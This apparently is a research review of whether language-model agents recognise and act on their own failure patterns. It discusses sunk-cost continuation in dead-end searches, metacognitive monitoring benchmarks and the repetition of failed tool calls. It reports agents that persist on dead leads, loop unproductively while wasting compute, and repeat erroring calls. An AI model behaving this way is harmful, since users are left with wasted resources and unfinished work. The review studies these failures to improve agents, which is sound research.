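# Whether language model agents recognise known failure patterns in their own ongoing work

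## What applying a known failure pattern to oneself requires

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as a web search, a command or a file edit, and reading the result. This work goes wrong in recurring ways, and many of these failure patterns have names. One is sunk-cost continuation, which means persisting with an approach because of the effort already put into it, when its prospects don't justify going on. A language model can usually explain this pattern well, but that doesn't establish whether an agent built on the model will notice when it is following the pattern and change course.

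Suppose a user asks an agent to find out who designed a railway bridge. An early search turns up a local engineering firm, and the agent follows the lead through the firm's catalogue, its partners, their obituaries and a trade directory. After nine searches the lead is exhausted, but the agent uses a tenth to try a different spelling of the firm's name. In a fresh conversation, the same model would correctly define this pattern, sunk-cost continuation, perhaps with the stock example of someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

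The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, executes its tool calls and tracks the state of the work. Everything from the user's question to the final answer makes up one run, or trajectory, and the written record of a run is its trace. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) writes a run as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), in which each *a* is an action and each *o* is what the agent reads before or after an action. Sunk-cost continuation is a pattern across the sequence rather than a property of any single *a*, because the tenth search would have been sensible as the first.

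### Description, recognition, control

Description means explaining a failure pattern correctly when someone asks about it in general. An evaluator can easily observe this by asking the question and grading the answer.

Recognition means identifying, during a run, that the run is now an instance of the pattern. The plainest evidence would be an unprompted remark in the trace, for example that the last six searches have added nothing and the lead is probably a dead end. The agent need not use the textbook name, but the remark has to appear in runs that have the problem and not in runs that don't. Otherwise it is a verbal habit. Upreti and colleagues list "unprompted failure detection" among their proposed measures and suggest giving agents unsolvable tasks to provoke it. Silence is harder to interpret, because a trace can omit something that influenced the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe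 experiments in which models used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

Control means changing what one does because of what one has recognised. A different next action is observable, but it is harder to show that recognition caused it. An agent whose harness cuts it off after ten searches also abandons the railway firm, without having recognised anything. Better evidence of control would be the agent dropping dead leads while still pursuing live ones on which it has spent as many searches.

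The tenth search in the example is sunk-cost continuation only if the agent runs it because of the nine earlier ones. An agent that overestimates the chance that an alternative spelling will work would produce the same trace. Experiments on sunk cost therefore have to vary the past investment while holding the prospects of success fixed.

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. Upreti and colleagues report that John Flavell distinguished metacognitive knowledge, which is what a person knows about how thinking works, including their own, from metacognitive experiences, such as a feeling of confidence, which arise during a task. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens added a model with two levels, an object level that does the task and a meta-level that monitors and controls it. Monitoring gives the meta-level information about how the work is going, which it can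 use to control the object level, for example by stopping the task or switching strategy.

Describing a failure pattern corresponds to metacognitive knowledge, recognising it in one's own work to monitoring, and acting on that recognition to control. The match between recognition and monitoring is loose, because most experiments on monitoring in language models ask for a confidence score, and a low score doesn't identify what is wrong. An agent may put its chances of success at 30% without realising that it is stuck on a dead lead.

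The two-level picture is useful because either half can work without the other. A system can receive a warning and carry on regardless, or it can apply a blanket policy, such as always stopping early, with no information about how the work is going. Upreti and colleagues apply this picture to agents and argue that common agent designs lack a meta-level for the run as a whole. They think self-reflection and retry loops come closest, but these usually revise one local answer. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it supplies a vocabulary and a hypothesis.

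### Why a good definition proves little

When a person defines a concept well, we generally assume they can recognise an example of it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this inference works for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few structured ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. A language model may not misunderstand concepts in the same ways, so it might pass every question that would expose a confused person and still misapply the concept.

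"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. It covered seven models and 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, including the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked whether particular examples were true instances of concepts they had defined correctly, they answered a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrongly (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is chance). They also failed at about 40% of tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. These averages include concepts as different as sonnets and Pareto optimality, so the rates for sunk cost alone may differ. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now, and newer ones may well do better.

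Even so, this test was easier than recognising the pattern during a run, because the question named the concept, the example was given all at once, and the model had no other task.

Nobody in the bridge search asks about sunk costs, so the agent would have to raise the question itself, out of all the questions it might raise. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a related gap, in which models correctly predict what other people believe but fail to behave accordingly. They offer three possible explanations: the models lack the capacity, they have it but don't use it spontaneously, or the relevant representations exist but have no connection to the choice of action. They also suggest that models may draw on the relevant knowledge only when the context *looks like* a problem of that kind. If something similar holds for failure patterns, the difficulty in the bridge search is that its trace looks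 like research into a railway firm rather than a psychology question. This is a conjecture carried over from another domain, but it would explain why a reminder might help an agent that already has the knowledge.

The evidence is also scattered. No single search result shows that the lead is a dead end, so the agent has to infer this from nine mildly disappointing pages with other material in between. Meanwhile, it is trying to identify a bridge, so after each new page it considers what to search for next, which is a question about the railway firm rather than about its own conduct.

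### Counting recognitions

Counting how often an agent catches itself is almost useless on its own as a measure of recognition.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 40 contain the failure pattern. The agent flags a run by stating during it that the pattern is present. It flags 12 of the 40 affected runs, a hit rate of 30%, and 6 of the 60 unaffected runs, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of its 18 flags, 12 are correct, or two thirds.

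Now suppose that the agent changes course in 6 of the 12 runs it has correctly flagged. It has then corrected 6 of the 40 affected runs, or 15%, which is its 30% hit rate multiplied by its 50% chance of acting on a hit. An agent that recognised every affected run but acted on only 15% of them would reach the same total. The practical reason to distinguish recognition from control is that these two agents would need quite different fixes.

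By comparison, an agent that flags every run has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. Of its 100 flags, 40 are right, but only because 40 of the 100 runs show the pattern. It abandons 60 sound runs if it acts on every flag, and if it learns to ignore its flags, it works as it did before it began flagging. Either way, it is no better at telling bad runs from good ones.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common the failure is. Suppose the first agent still flags 30% of runs that contain the pattern and 10% of runs that don't, but only 10 runs in 100 contain it. The agent then makes 3 correct flags and 9 false ones, so three in four flags are wrong. A monitor that performs acceptably on a test set with many failures can therefore produce mostly false flags in ordinary use, where failures are rarer.

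Some models do flag nearly everything. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 quiz-style items. On five of its six tasks, the model had to choose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The main measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. (The invented agent above would score 20 points, and the one that flags everything would score zero.) DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on these five tasks. It had answered every item correctly on four of them, so all its withdrawals on those four were false alarms.

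Five other models erred in the opposite direction and kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli calls this behaviour consistent with monitoring without control. It is just as consistent with no monitoring, since keeping an answer doesn't show whether the model doubted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discriminated best, with a difference of 39.4 points. Each model completed the test battery only once.

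### Signals that change nothing

Better evidence for monitoring without control comes from studies that first show that a monitoring signal exists. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chances on a problem before solving it and to rate their answer afterwards. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the length of the models' reasoning did not consistently rise or fall with the ratings.

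The researchers then built a harness that used the ratings to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try again, and accuracy over 1,859 benchmark questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Some of that gain presumably comes from the extra attempts, 2.4 per question on average. But a comparison method that made four attempts at every question and combined them reached only 53.7%, so the ratings seem to have helped once an outside rule acted on them. The questions were reasoning problems, though, not long agent runs.

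*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing agents. It gave 16 models 597 constructed tasks in which they could proceed alone, use a tool or defer, and measured how often a model proceeded alone in a subject where it was weak and got the answer wrong. The average rate was 0.600 when models received no special information, 0.605 when they received their own past scores by subject, and 0.514 when they were also told how to use those scores. It fell to 0.143 when an external system made the decision instead of the model.

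Giving the system the scores, which are metacognitive knowledge in Flavell's sense, made almost no difference on its own (0.600 against 0.605). The drop to 0.143 needs more caution, because a deferred task cannot count as a confident failure, and the system would have succeeded on 38.7% of the tasks it deferred. With a helper who was right only about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a real gain but much smaller than the drop to 0.143 suggests. Wang concludes that only outside constraint works, which is hard to reconcile with the significant effect of the plain instruction.

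The broader literature reports similar findings. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that models can predict their own success to a limited degree, but that this monitoring "generally does not translate to reliable strategic adaptation". It also reports that models are poor at judging when to persist, for instance with a search, and when to move on, which is the bridge problem. The survey cautions that studies in this area differ so much in their tasks and measures that their findings are hard to compare. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise conclude that models often do not use monitoring signals to regulate their behaviour, but their chapter draws on the survey, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

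### Two families of remedy

If nothing during a run prompts an agent to check for a failure pattern, it can plan for one beforehand. Prospective hedging, a descriptive label rather than an established term, means stating before acting how the work may fail, or how likely it is to fail, and attaching a safeguard. The safeguard may be a check, a stop condition or lower confidence in the result, but a warning without one does not qualify. For example, before its first search, the agent might write that the engineering firm could be a dead end and that it will drop the firm after three searches in a row without new information. It makes this commitment before it has put any work into the firm, and counting empty searches is easier than judging whether it is continuing because of sunk cost. Hedging covers only the failures that someone foresaw, and it works only if the agent remembers to check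 its own condition when the time comes.

In-task self-monitoring means that an agent checks its own recent steps for signs of failure while it can still change course. It may do this on its own initiative or at a checkpoint, a set moment when it must pause and look back. A harness can impose checkpoints, say after every five actions, and supply a list of named failures to check against. This gathers the scattered evidence in one place and interrupts the task long enough for the agent to consider it. However, the model reviewing the steps is the same one that chose them, and it has the same trace in front of it. If it chose to run a tenth search, it may find that search just as reasonable on review. Or it may start to answer yes every time it is asked whether something is wrong.

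## Sunk cost in written scenarios and after dead-end searches

Whether the tenth search for the bridge's designer is a mistake depends on what that search can still achieve. An agent should continue only if the value it can still expect to gain exceeds the cost it still has to pay. For a single search, this means

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the search finds the designer, *V* is what the answer is worth and *c* is what the search costs.

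Suppose the answer is worth 30 times the effort of one search, so that *V* = 30 and *c* = 1. A search with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of 3 and is worth making. At 2% the expected value is 0.6, and the agent should stop. The effort spent on the nine earlier searches does not affect this calculation.

If the agent has only a few searches left, *c* also includes what it could have gained by using the search elsewhere. A lead with a 5% chance of success has an expected value of 1.5, which exceeds *c* for the search alone, but the agent should still drop it if an untried county archive offers a 10% chance. An agent can therefore show sunk-cost behaviour by failing to switch to a better lead, as well as by failing to stop searching.

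Past spending does not enter the rule, but past failures may, because they can be evidence about *p*. Suppose the agent starts by giving the railway firm a 50% chance of being a live lead, and that each search on a live lead has a 20% chance of finding the answer. The first search then has a 10% chance of success. After *n* failures, the chance that the lead is live has fallen to 0.8ⁿ / (1 + 0.8ⁿ), and *p* is a fifth of that. After nine failures, the lead has a 12% chance of being live and the next search has a 2.4% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.71, below its cost of 1. On these numbers, the eighth search was just worth making (1.04) and the ninth was not (0.86). The agent should abandon the firm because the searches failed, regardless of what they cost.

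How much a failure reveals depends on how often good leads fail too. In this example, one empty search lowers the chance that the lead is good only from 50% to 44%. *Agon* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, describes the opposite error to sunk cost, in which the system drops an idea as infeasible after one negative experiment, although first experiments fail so often that a bug is the more likely explanation. Similarly, in *InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, an agent stopped a training run that needed about ten hours to look for a faster method, although it knew it had about 21 hours of budget left, and got a worse result. Both are anecdotes, but they are a reason not to score an agent simply on how early it stops.

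Past work can also matter legitimately by reducing the work that remains. If a ten-hour training run is six hours in, only four hours remain, which is a good reason to let it finish. An agent that continues for this reason looks the same from the outside as one that continues because of the six hours already run.

### The human effect

The psychologist Barry Staw ran the classic experiment on people in 1976. As Barkett, Long and Kröger recount in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), participants made a series of business investment decisions, and Staw varied whether they were personally responsible for the first decision and whether it had turned out well. They were most likely to put more into the original choice when they had been responsible for it and it had gone badly, a pattern researchers call escalation of commitment.

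In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer focused on the effect of money already spent. In their best-known experiment, people who had paid full price for a theatre season ticket went to more plays in the following months than people who had received a discount, although the plays were the same. Arkes and Blumer attributed the effect to "the desire not to appear wasteful", as quoted in *The Sunk Cost Fallacy*, an article by the consultancy Leadership IQ.

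If responsibility explains the sunk cost effect, an agent should be less willing to abandon its own work than work it inherited. If the cause is reluctance to waste, it should be less willing to stop after a large investment than after a small one. A language model has no savings or reputation to protect, but it could have learned either pattern from its training text, much of which was written by people who do.

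### Scenarios on paper

The simplest test gives a model a short story about a failing project and varies whether the story mentions money already spent. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran this test on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The sunk-cost effect is the share of responses that continue the project when the story mentions the money already spent, minus the share that continue it when the story doesn't. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 percentage points.

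Bose also varied whether the prompt named the effect under study, whether the story was a textbook business case or an invented project, and whether the model received an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. Each of the twelve combinations had 160 responses. The effect was zero in nine of them. In the other three it was 0.6, −1.3 and −1.9 points, which is about what a few stray responses would produce.

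Naming the sunk cost effect in the prompt didn't lead the model to show it, although naming a famous experiment did change the same model's behaviour in another part of the study. There, the model faced a unanimous group giving an obviously wrong answer, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. It never went along with the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named Asch's experiment.

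The result is less informative about agents than it looks. Bose's stories state that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective, so the model can accept that answer without applying the stopping rule, whereas an agent in the middle of a search has to work out the prospects for itself. If the model turns down every hopeless project anyway, mentioning past spending can also make little difference. The comparison with humans is loose because the 35 points come from earlier experiments rather than from people who read Bose's stories.

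Bose tested only one model, gpt-oss-120B, with one scenario of each kind. The null result is probably not specific to that model, because a 2026 study by Pagliaro, which Bose cites, found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

Barkett and colleagues adapted Staw's experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a financial executive who divided $20 million between two divisions, one of which had received $10 million five years earlier. When that first investment had gone badly, the model gave the same division $4.65 million on average if it had made the first decision itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had made it. Responsibility for the first decision thus made o4-mini slightly less committed to the division, the opposite of its effect on Staw's participants. The outcome of the first investment mattered far more, as the division received over $14 million after a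 good result, whoever had made the first decision.

Barkett and colleagues did find heavy escalation in a version with more pressure. The model played a vice president who had championed the failing division for more than twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the prompt also tied the character's stock options to the division, and added a divorce and a child's college fees. The options gave the character a selfish but forward-looking reason to fund the division, because they would gain value if it recovered. The experiment had no version with the same history and no options, so nobody can tell how much of the 69% comes from past commitment.

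The researchers also had two copies of the model discuss the investment. They report escalation in 99.2% of cases when the copies were equals and 46.2% when one was in charge. These figures may be unreliable because the results table is inconsistent. It lists one division's average share as 99.2% in the first group and 46.2% in the second, but 48.7% overall. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73%.

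An older and broader test found a small effect in the same direction as in people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of management decisions that differed only in a detail meant to trigger the bias. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 if the detail made no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, which is the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. It scored −0.43 for status-quo bias, so it leaned towards change. The models date from 2024, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

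In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused those tests on three models of a similar age and tried to correct the biases with prompts. The prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4% for a group of judgement biases that included sunk cost, though the effect on sunk cost alone may have been different.

The scenario results differ partly because the researchers changed different things along with the past investment. Bose's stories state the prospects outright, and the model relies on them. Staw's design leaves the model to infer the prospects from past results, and o4-mini moved money away from the weaker division. The stock options in the high-pressure version raise *V*, the value of a recovery to the person deciding, so a high allocation there need not involve sunk cost. The 0.12 for GPT-4o comes from a graded scale and many scenarios, which could detect a slight tendency that a yes-or-no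 question about a hopeless project would miss.

In all of these experiments the past investment belongs to a story, and the prompt asks outright what to do about the money.

### Ten searches down the wrong path

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, put the past investment in the agent's own transcript. They generated 200 fictional worlds for this experiment, each with a question and at most a few dozen very short documents. Because the names and facts were new, a model couldn't answer from memory.

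One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. They show that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, that Dagny Hollman led this delegation and was the curator, that she left in 1951 to set up an organisation in Harrowgate, and that this organisation was Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents runs from the Trials' organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to a firm called Meridian Analytics, but never connects to the answer.

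The agent could make 12 calls, each either a search that returned up to three documents or a request to open one document in full. Before the first call, the researchers added ten fabricated steps along the committee chain to its transcript. They wrote the steps in the format of the agent's own tool calls and included the results that the search tool would have returned. A user message then told the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off and answer the question. The ten steps didn't count towards the 12 calls, so the agent had the same budget as one with no history.

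A long transcript might impair an agent whatever it contains, so Xiao and Yu also tested a neutral history of searches for unrelated documents from the same world. It had the same number of steps, the same number of results per step and nearly the same length.

An agent counted as having switched strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain. An agent with no history has nothing to switch from, so for that agent the measure only shows whether it ever searched in the right place. The measure is also lenient, since an agent can waste most of its calls on the committee and still count as having switched.

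Write *p*₀ for the switch rate with no history, *p*N for the rate after the neutral history and *p*D for the rate after the dead-end history. The total drop then splits into two parts:

*p*₀ − *p*D = (*p*₀ − *p*N) + (*p*N − *p*D)

The first bracket is the effect of carrying any history of that length, and the second is the additional effect of the dead-end content. Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, switched 100% of the time at baseline, in 174 of 200 worlds (87%) after the neutral history, and in 47 of 200 (23.5%) after the dead-end one. Of its total drop of 76.5 points, 13 came from the length of the history and 63.5 from its content.

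The other models came nowhere near this. All of them switched every time when they had no history.

| Model | Switched after neutral history (%) | Switched after dead-end history (%) | Drop from dead-end content (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0 | 23.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
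| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |

Eight of the nine models show a statistically detectable effect, but for seven of those eight it is between 3.6 and 17.4 points. GPT-5.6 Luna's effect comes from seven of 197 worlds. Claude Opus 5 lost about twice as much as the older and smaller Sonnet 4.6, so a stronger model isn't necessarily safer. The study's tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing from the comparison because its safety layer blocks fabricated tool histories.

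Even the small drops count as errors under the stopping rule. Ten steps without an answer are evidence against the committee chain, so an agent that learned from them should have been at least as willing to look elsewhere as an agent with an irrelevant history.

### Whether the cost is what holds them

These results show that the content of earlier work can keep an agent on a bad path. Dead-end and neutral histories differ in several ways, so the results don't yet show that the effort already spent has this effect.

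Xiao and Yu tested one part of the explanation for human sunk-cost behaviour by changing who had supposedly done the work. They replaced the fabricated tool calls with a written summary, one line per step, and introduced it either as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant. They found no statistically significant difference in switching for any of the ten models. The largest gap was 8 points, for Qwen3-Next, which switched less after the other assistant's work, the opposite of what Staw's account predicts.

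This is decent evidence against an effect of personal responsibility, but it doesn't rule out sunk cost. Gwern Branwen's *‘sunk cost bias’ directory* lists a 2018 paper by Olivola on an "interpersonal" sunk-cost effect, in which people take account of what somebody else has spent. The test may also have left little room for a difference to show. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed gaps of exactly zero, and the intervals suggest they switched in nearly every run under both labels. If so, the dead end hardly ever held Opus 5 back when presented as a summary, compared with 15% of worlds when presented as a series of tool calls. That would suggest that the format of the history matters more than whose work it records, although Xiao and Yu did not set out to compare the formats.

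Imitation of the transcript is a more natural explanation for such a pattern. A language model generates text that fits what came before, and after ten consecutive searches about one committee, an eleventh fits. The neutral history has no such run to continue, because its searches jump between unrelated names. Xiao and Yu also tried histories of two and five steps, and Qwen3-Next's switch rate had already dropped sharply after two. This supports imitation for that model, because two searches are a small investment but may be enough to establish a pattern.

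The agent may also have stayed with the committee because the user seemed to want that. After the fabricated steps, the user asks it to continue from where it left off. This reads as a request to keep following the committee when the history is the dead-end one, but it specifies almost nothing when the history is neutral, because there was no line of inquiry to resume. Matching the two histories in length doesn't remove this difference.

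Finally, the dead-end chain leads towards an organisation, which is what the question asks for. Some agents may have taken Meridian Analytics for the answer and stopped looking. An agent could misread the evidence this way even if it had put no earlier effort into the search. The neutral history contains no such candidate.

Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version without fabricated steps. The agent did all its own searching, but the search tool favoured dead-end documents for the first five searches and then behaved normally. Among the runs that reached a normal search, the switching rate was 96% for Qwen3-Next, 85.4% for Opus 5, 48.7% for Haiku 4.5 and between 77% and 100% for every other model.

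This is weak evidence that agents readily leave dead ends they reached themselves. The 96% comes from only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs, because most ended before the first normal search. Those 25 are not a fair sample, since an agent that keeps searching after five poor results is probably more inclined to explore than one that has already given an answer. Qwen3-Next switched in 12% of all 200 runs, but that figure doesn't separate runs that persisted with the dead end from runs that stopped before they had a chance to switch. This version also used five steps instead of ten and had no neutral comparison, so comparing its 96% with the earlier 23.5% would show little.

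Research on humans and animals has the same kind of problem. In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, Ott, Masset and colleagues challenge a study that reported sunk-cost behaviour in humans, mice and rats, showing that rational decision-makers can produce the same pattern through attrition. Those who have waited a long time for a reward tend to have valued it highly from the start, so they are more likely to keep waiting. In Xiao and Yu's exploratory version, attrition probably has the opposite effect, making the remaining agents look more flexible than they are.

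"Sunk cost" is a doubtful name for the effect of the fabricated histories. The evidence better supports the view that agents tend to follow the direction of the transcript in front of them, and that one model does so to an extreme degree. Imitation, obedience or a tempting wrong answer could each produce this, and the experiment can't separate them. A cleaner test would keep the ten steps identical and vary only their stated price, for instance a cent per search in one version and ten dollars in another, with further searches costing the same in both. If agents switched less after the expensive history, the past cost would have to be the cause.

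The problem matters in practice whether or not it is called sunk cost. Harnesses often save a transcript and have an agent resume from it, sometimes telling it to continue where it left off. A reminder about the sunk cost fallacy might not address the cause then. A user who wants a fresh look could leave out the instruction to continue, or pass on a summary instead of the full record, though Xiao and Yu's results are only weak evidence that a summary would help.

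The study also provides more evidence about control than about recognition, because its measure doesn't show what the agents noticed. An agent might search elsewhere without ever judging the committee to be a dead end, and an agent that stayed might have had doubts but carried on.

### Persistence without a fabricated past

Agents also settle on poor choices when nobody has planted anything in their history. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times in a row which of two peers to hand work to, one of which was better. In most runs they settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, and it was often the worse one. A standard algorithm that keeps testing both options mostly found the better peer. Sunk cost is an unlikely explanation because the agents had invested very little when they settled on a peer. They seem to have stopped gathering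 information too early to find out which peer was better.

*OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, reports similar behaviour. In 38 of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the agent settled early on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. Because this count covers only failed runs, it can't show how often early commitment leads to failure. The remedy would also differ from the one for sunk cost. An agent that has never tried a second approach needs to estimate what that approach might offer, and telling it to ignore the effort it has already made doesn't give it that estimate.

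A model may also put extra effort into a losing task simply because it hasn't reached an answer, without giving any weight to what it has already written. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared attempts at the same problems and found that reasoning models generate more text when they get a problem wrong than when they get it right. Humans spend less time on the problems they get wrong.

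*The Autonomous Sunk-Cost Fallacy* (2026), a preprint from Neuralchemy labs, claims to have found sunk-cost bias in live runs. Each of 13 models wrote machine learning code in a loop that ran the code and returned the results, with a very high limit on the number of rounds. The experiment tested whether the models would stop by themselves once their results levelled off. According to the preprint, leading commercial models and general-purpose local models continued in unproductive loops, while newer models specialised in code recognised the plateau and stopped.

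On the project's code page, m4vic's *AEOS* presents this prompt as the one for the single-agent experiments. It invites the agent to output the word STOP when further improvement is unlikely, and tells it not to waste compute on gains of 0.001%. But the prompt assigns no cost to another round, so the stopping rule has no value for *c*. It also asks for code only, with no explanations, so the agent has no room to write down an assessment of its progress before choosing between another attempt and ending the project.

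Late stopping under these conditions is a real and wasteful failure, but the design can't show that sunk cost causes it. An agent may carry on because it overestimates the next model's chances, or because the prompt mostly asks for code. To show sunk cost, the researchers would need to compare agents that face the same plateau and the same odds of improvement but have already put in different amounts of work. Comparing a short run with a long one wouldn't be enough, because fifty rounds without improvement are also stronger evidence of a plateau than five, and should make an agent more willing to stop.

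## Repeating a tool call that has just failed

Whether an agent repeats a tool call after reading an error is a simpler test than whether it recognises a dead lead. The error is a single message directly before the next action, while the evidence of a dead lead builds up over many searches, so recognising one takes judgement.

Suppose a user asks an office assistant for a colleague's email address. The agent calls `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the tool's name is `find_contact`, without the "s". The harness cannot run the call, so it records the call in the transcript exactly as the agent wrote it, followed by an error message that no such tool exists. It then sends the model the whole transcript, which contains the model's instructions, the list of tools, the user's request, the failed call and the error. The model writes the next call one token (a word or a piece of one) at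 a time.

Repeating a failed call is often the right thing to do after a timeout, but a call with a misspelled tool name will fail every time.

### How the record of an error changes the next call

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether recording a failure makes a model less likely to repeat it. The study covered six small models from four families. They had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), while many larger models have hundreds of billions or more.

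The models did not make the mistakes themselves. Gumaan took correct calls and broke them in fixed ways, for example by misspelling the tool's name, dropping a required argument or writing a date in the wrong format. He then computed how likely each model was to write the broken call before the attempt, and how likely it was to do so after the harness had recorded the call and its error. He calls the difference the corrective gain:

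*G* = ln P(*a* | *C*) − ln P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*)

Here *a* is the failed call, *C* is the transcript before it and *e* is the error message. A positive *G* means that the record of the failure made the call less likely, as harness designers intend, and a negative *G* means that the record made it more likely.

*G* was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 nats (natural-log units), so the record multiplied the call's probability by about 35 million, or 2.8 per token. The total is less dramatic than it sounds because any exact string of text starts out extremely improbable.

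Two other measures are easier to interpret. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54% on average. Gumaan also tested greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely token. The model never produced the failed call before the error, but reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases afterwards.

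| Model | Failed call's share before (%) | Failed call's share after (%) | Exact repeats after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14.2 | 87.5 | 43 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.7 | 75.3 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 60.2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.9 | 24.6 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5.0 | 47.6 | 27 |

The three SmolLM2 models account for almost all of the 19%. The failed call also became more likely for the other three models, but it rarely or never became the most likely thing for them to write.

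Three of the models also repaired short Python programs, with real error messages from the interpreter. The effect per token was about the same size.

### The text of the call and the content of the error

The record of a failure puts the text of the call into the transcript, and it also informs the model that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan used a control observation that acknowledged the call without reporting whether it had worked. With *n* for this neutral message, the total effect splits into two parts:

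−*G* = [ln P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*) − ln P(*a* | *C*)] + [ln P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*) − ln P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second is the additional effect of the error message. In the office tasks, the call's presence accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The error message, which should have made repetition less likely, made it slightly more likely still, perhaps because it names the tool and the argument again.

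Gumaan attributes the repetition to copying. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict the same continuation. Once the agent has begun a call with "find_", the transcript contains a recent example of what comes next. Gumaan did not examine the inside of the models, so induction heads are a plausible but undemonstrated cause.

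Several variations fit this explanation, though. Repetition became more likely when the error message quoted the failed call, and much more likely when the same call had already failed twice. A longer error message that gave the tool's correct usage made no measurable difference. Because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, it also became more likely after the failure, but by only 4.3 nats.

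The comparison most relevant to recognition replaced the error with an invented success message. For five of the six models, this changed the log-probability of writing the call again by less than one nat. For the sixth, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the log-probability was 2.9 nats higher after a failure than after a success. A model that had registered the failure and was using that information should have treated the two transcripts very differently. In the programming tasks, the interpreter's error messages made repetition slightly less likely, so the models were not completely insensitive to them.

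### A prohibition, a description and a block

Gumaan added an instruction telling the model not to repeat a call that had already failed and to change the call before trying again. The instruction had essentially no effect on the log-probability of repeating the call, which changed by +0.07 nats (interval −0.07 to +0.21).

Gumaan points to research showing that naming a forbidden thing can make it more likely. This fits poorly here because the instruction did not name any particular call. A simpler explanation is that obeying the instruction requires the model to recognise that the call it is about to write has already failed, which it seems unable to do. However, the measurement can't rule out a failure of control, because a model that recognised the failed call but copied it anyway would give the same result.

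Changing the transcript worked much better. In one version, the harness deleted the failed call and inserted a short description of the problem, for example that an argument name was not recognised. This lowered the log-probability of repeating the call by 13.2 nats, about three quarters of the original effect. On the two models where Gumaan compared them, a note saying only that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well. The improvement therefore came from removing the text of the call, so it is not evidence that the model understood what had gone wrong.

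These are measurements of probability at a single point. Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 office tasks on its own, with up to six steps each and greedy decoding. One version of the harness prevented the model from completing any call string that had already failed.

| What the harness did | Tasks solved (%) | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one (%) | Runs ending in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
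| Kept the call and the error | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Also told the model not to repeat | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33 | 16 | 8 |
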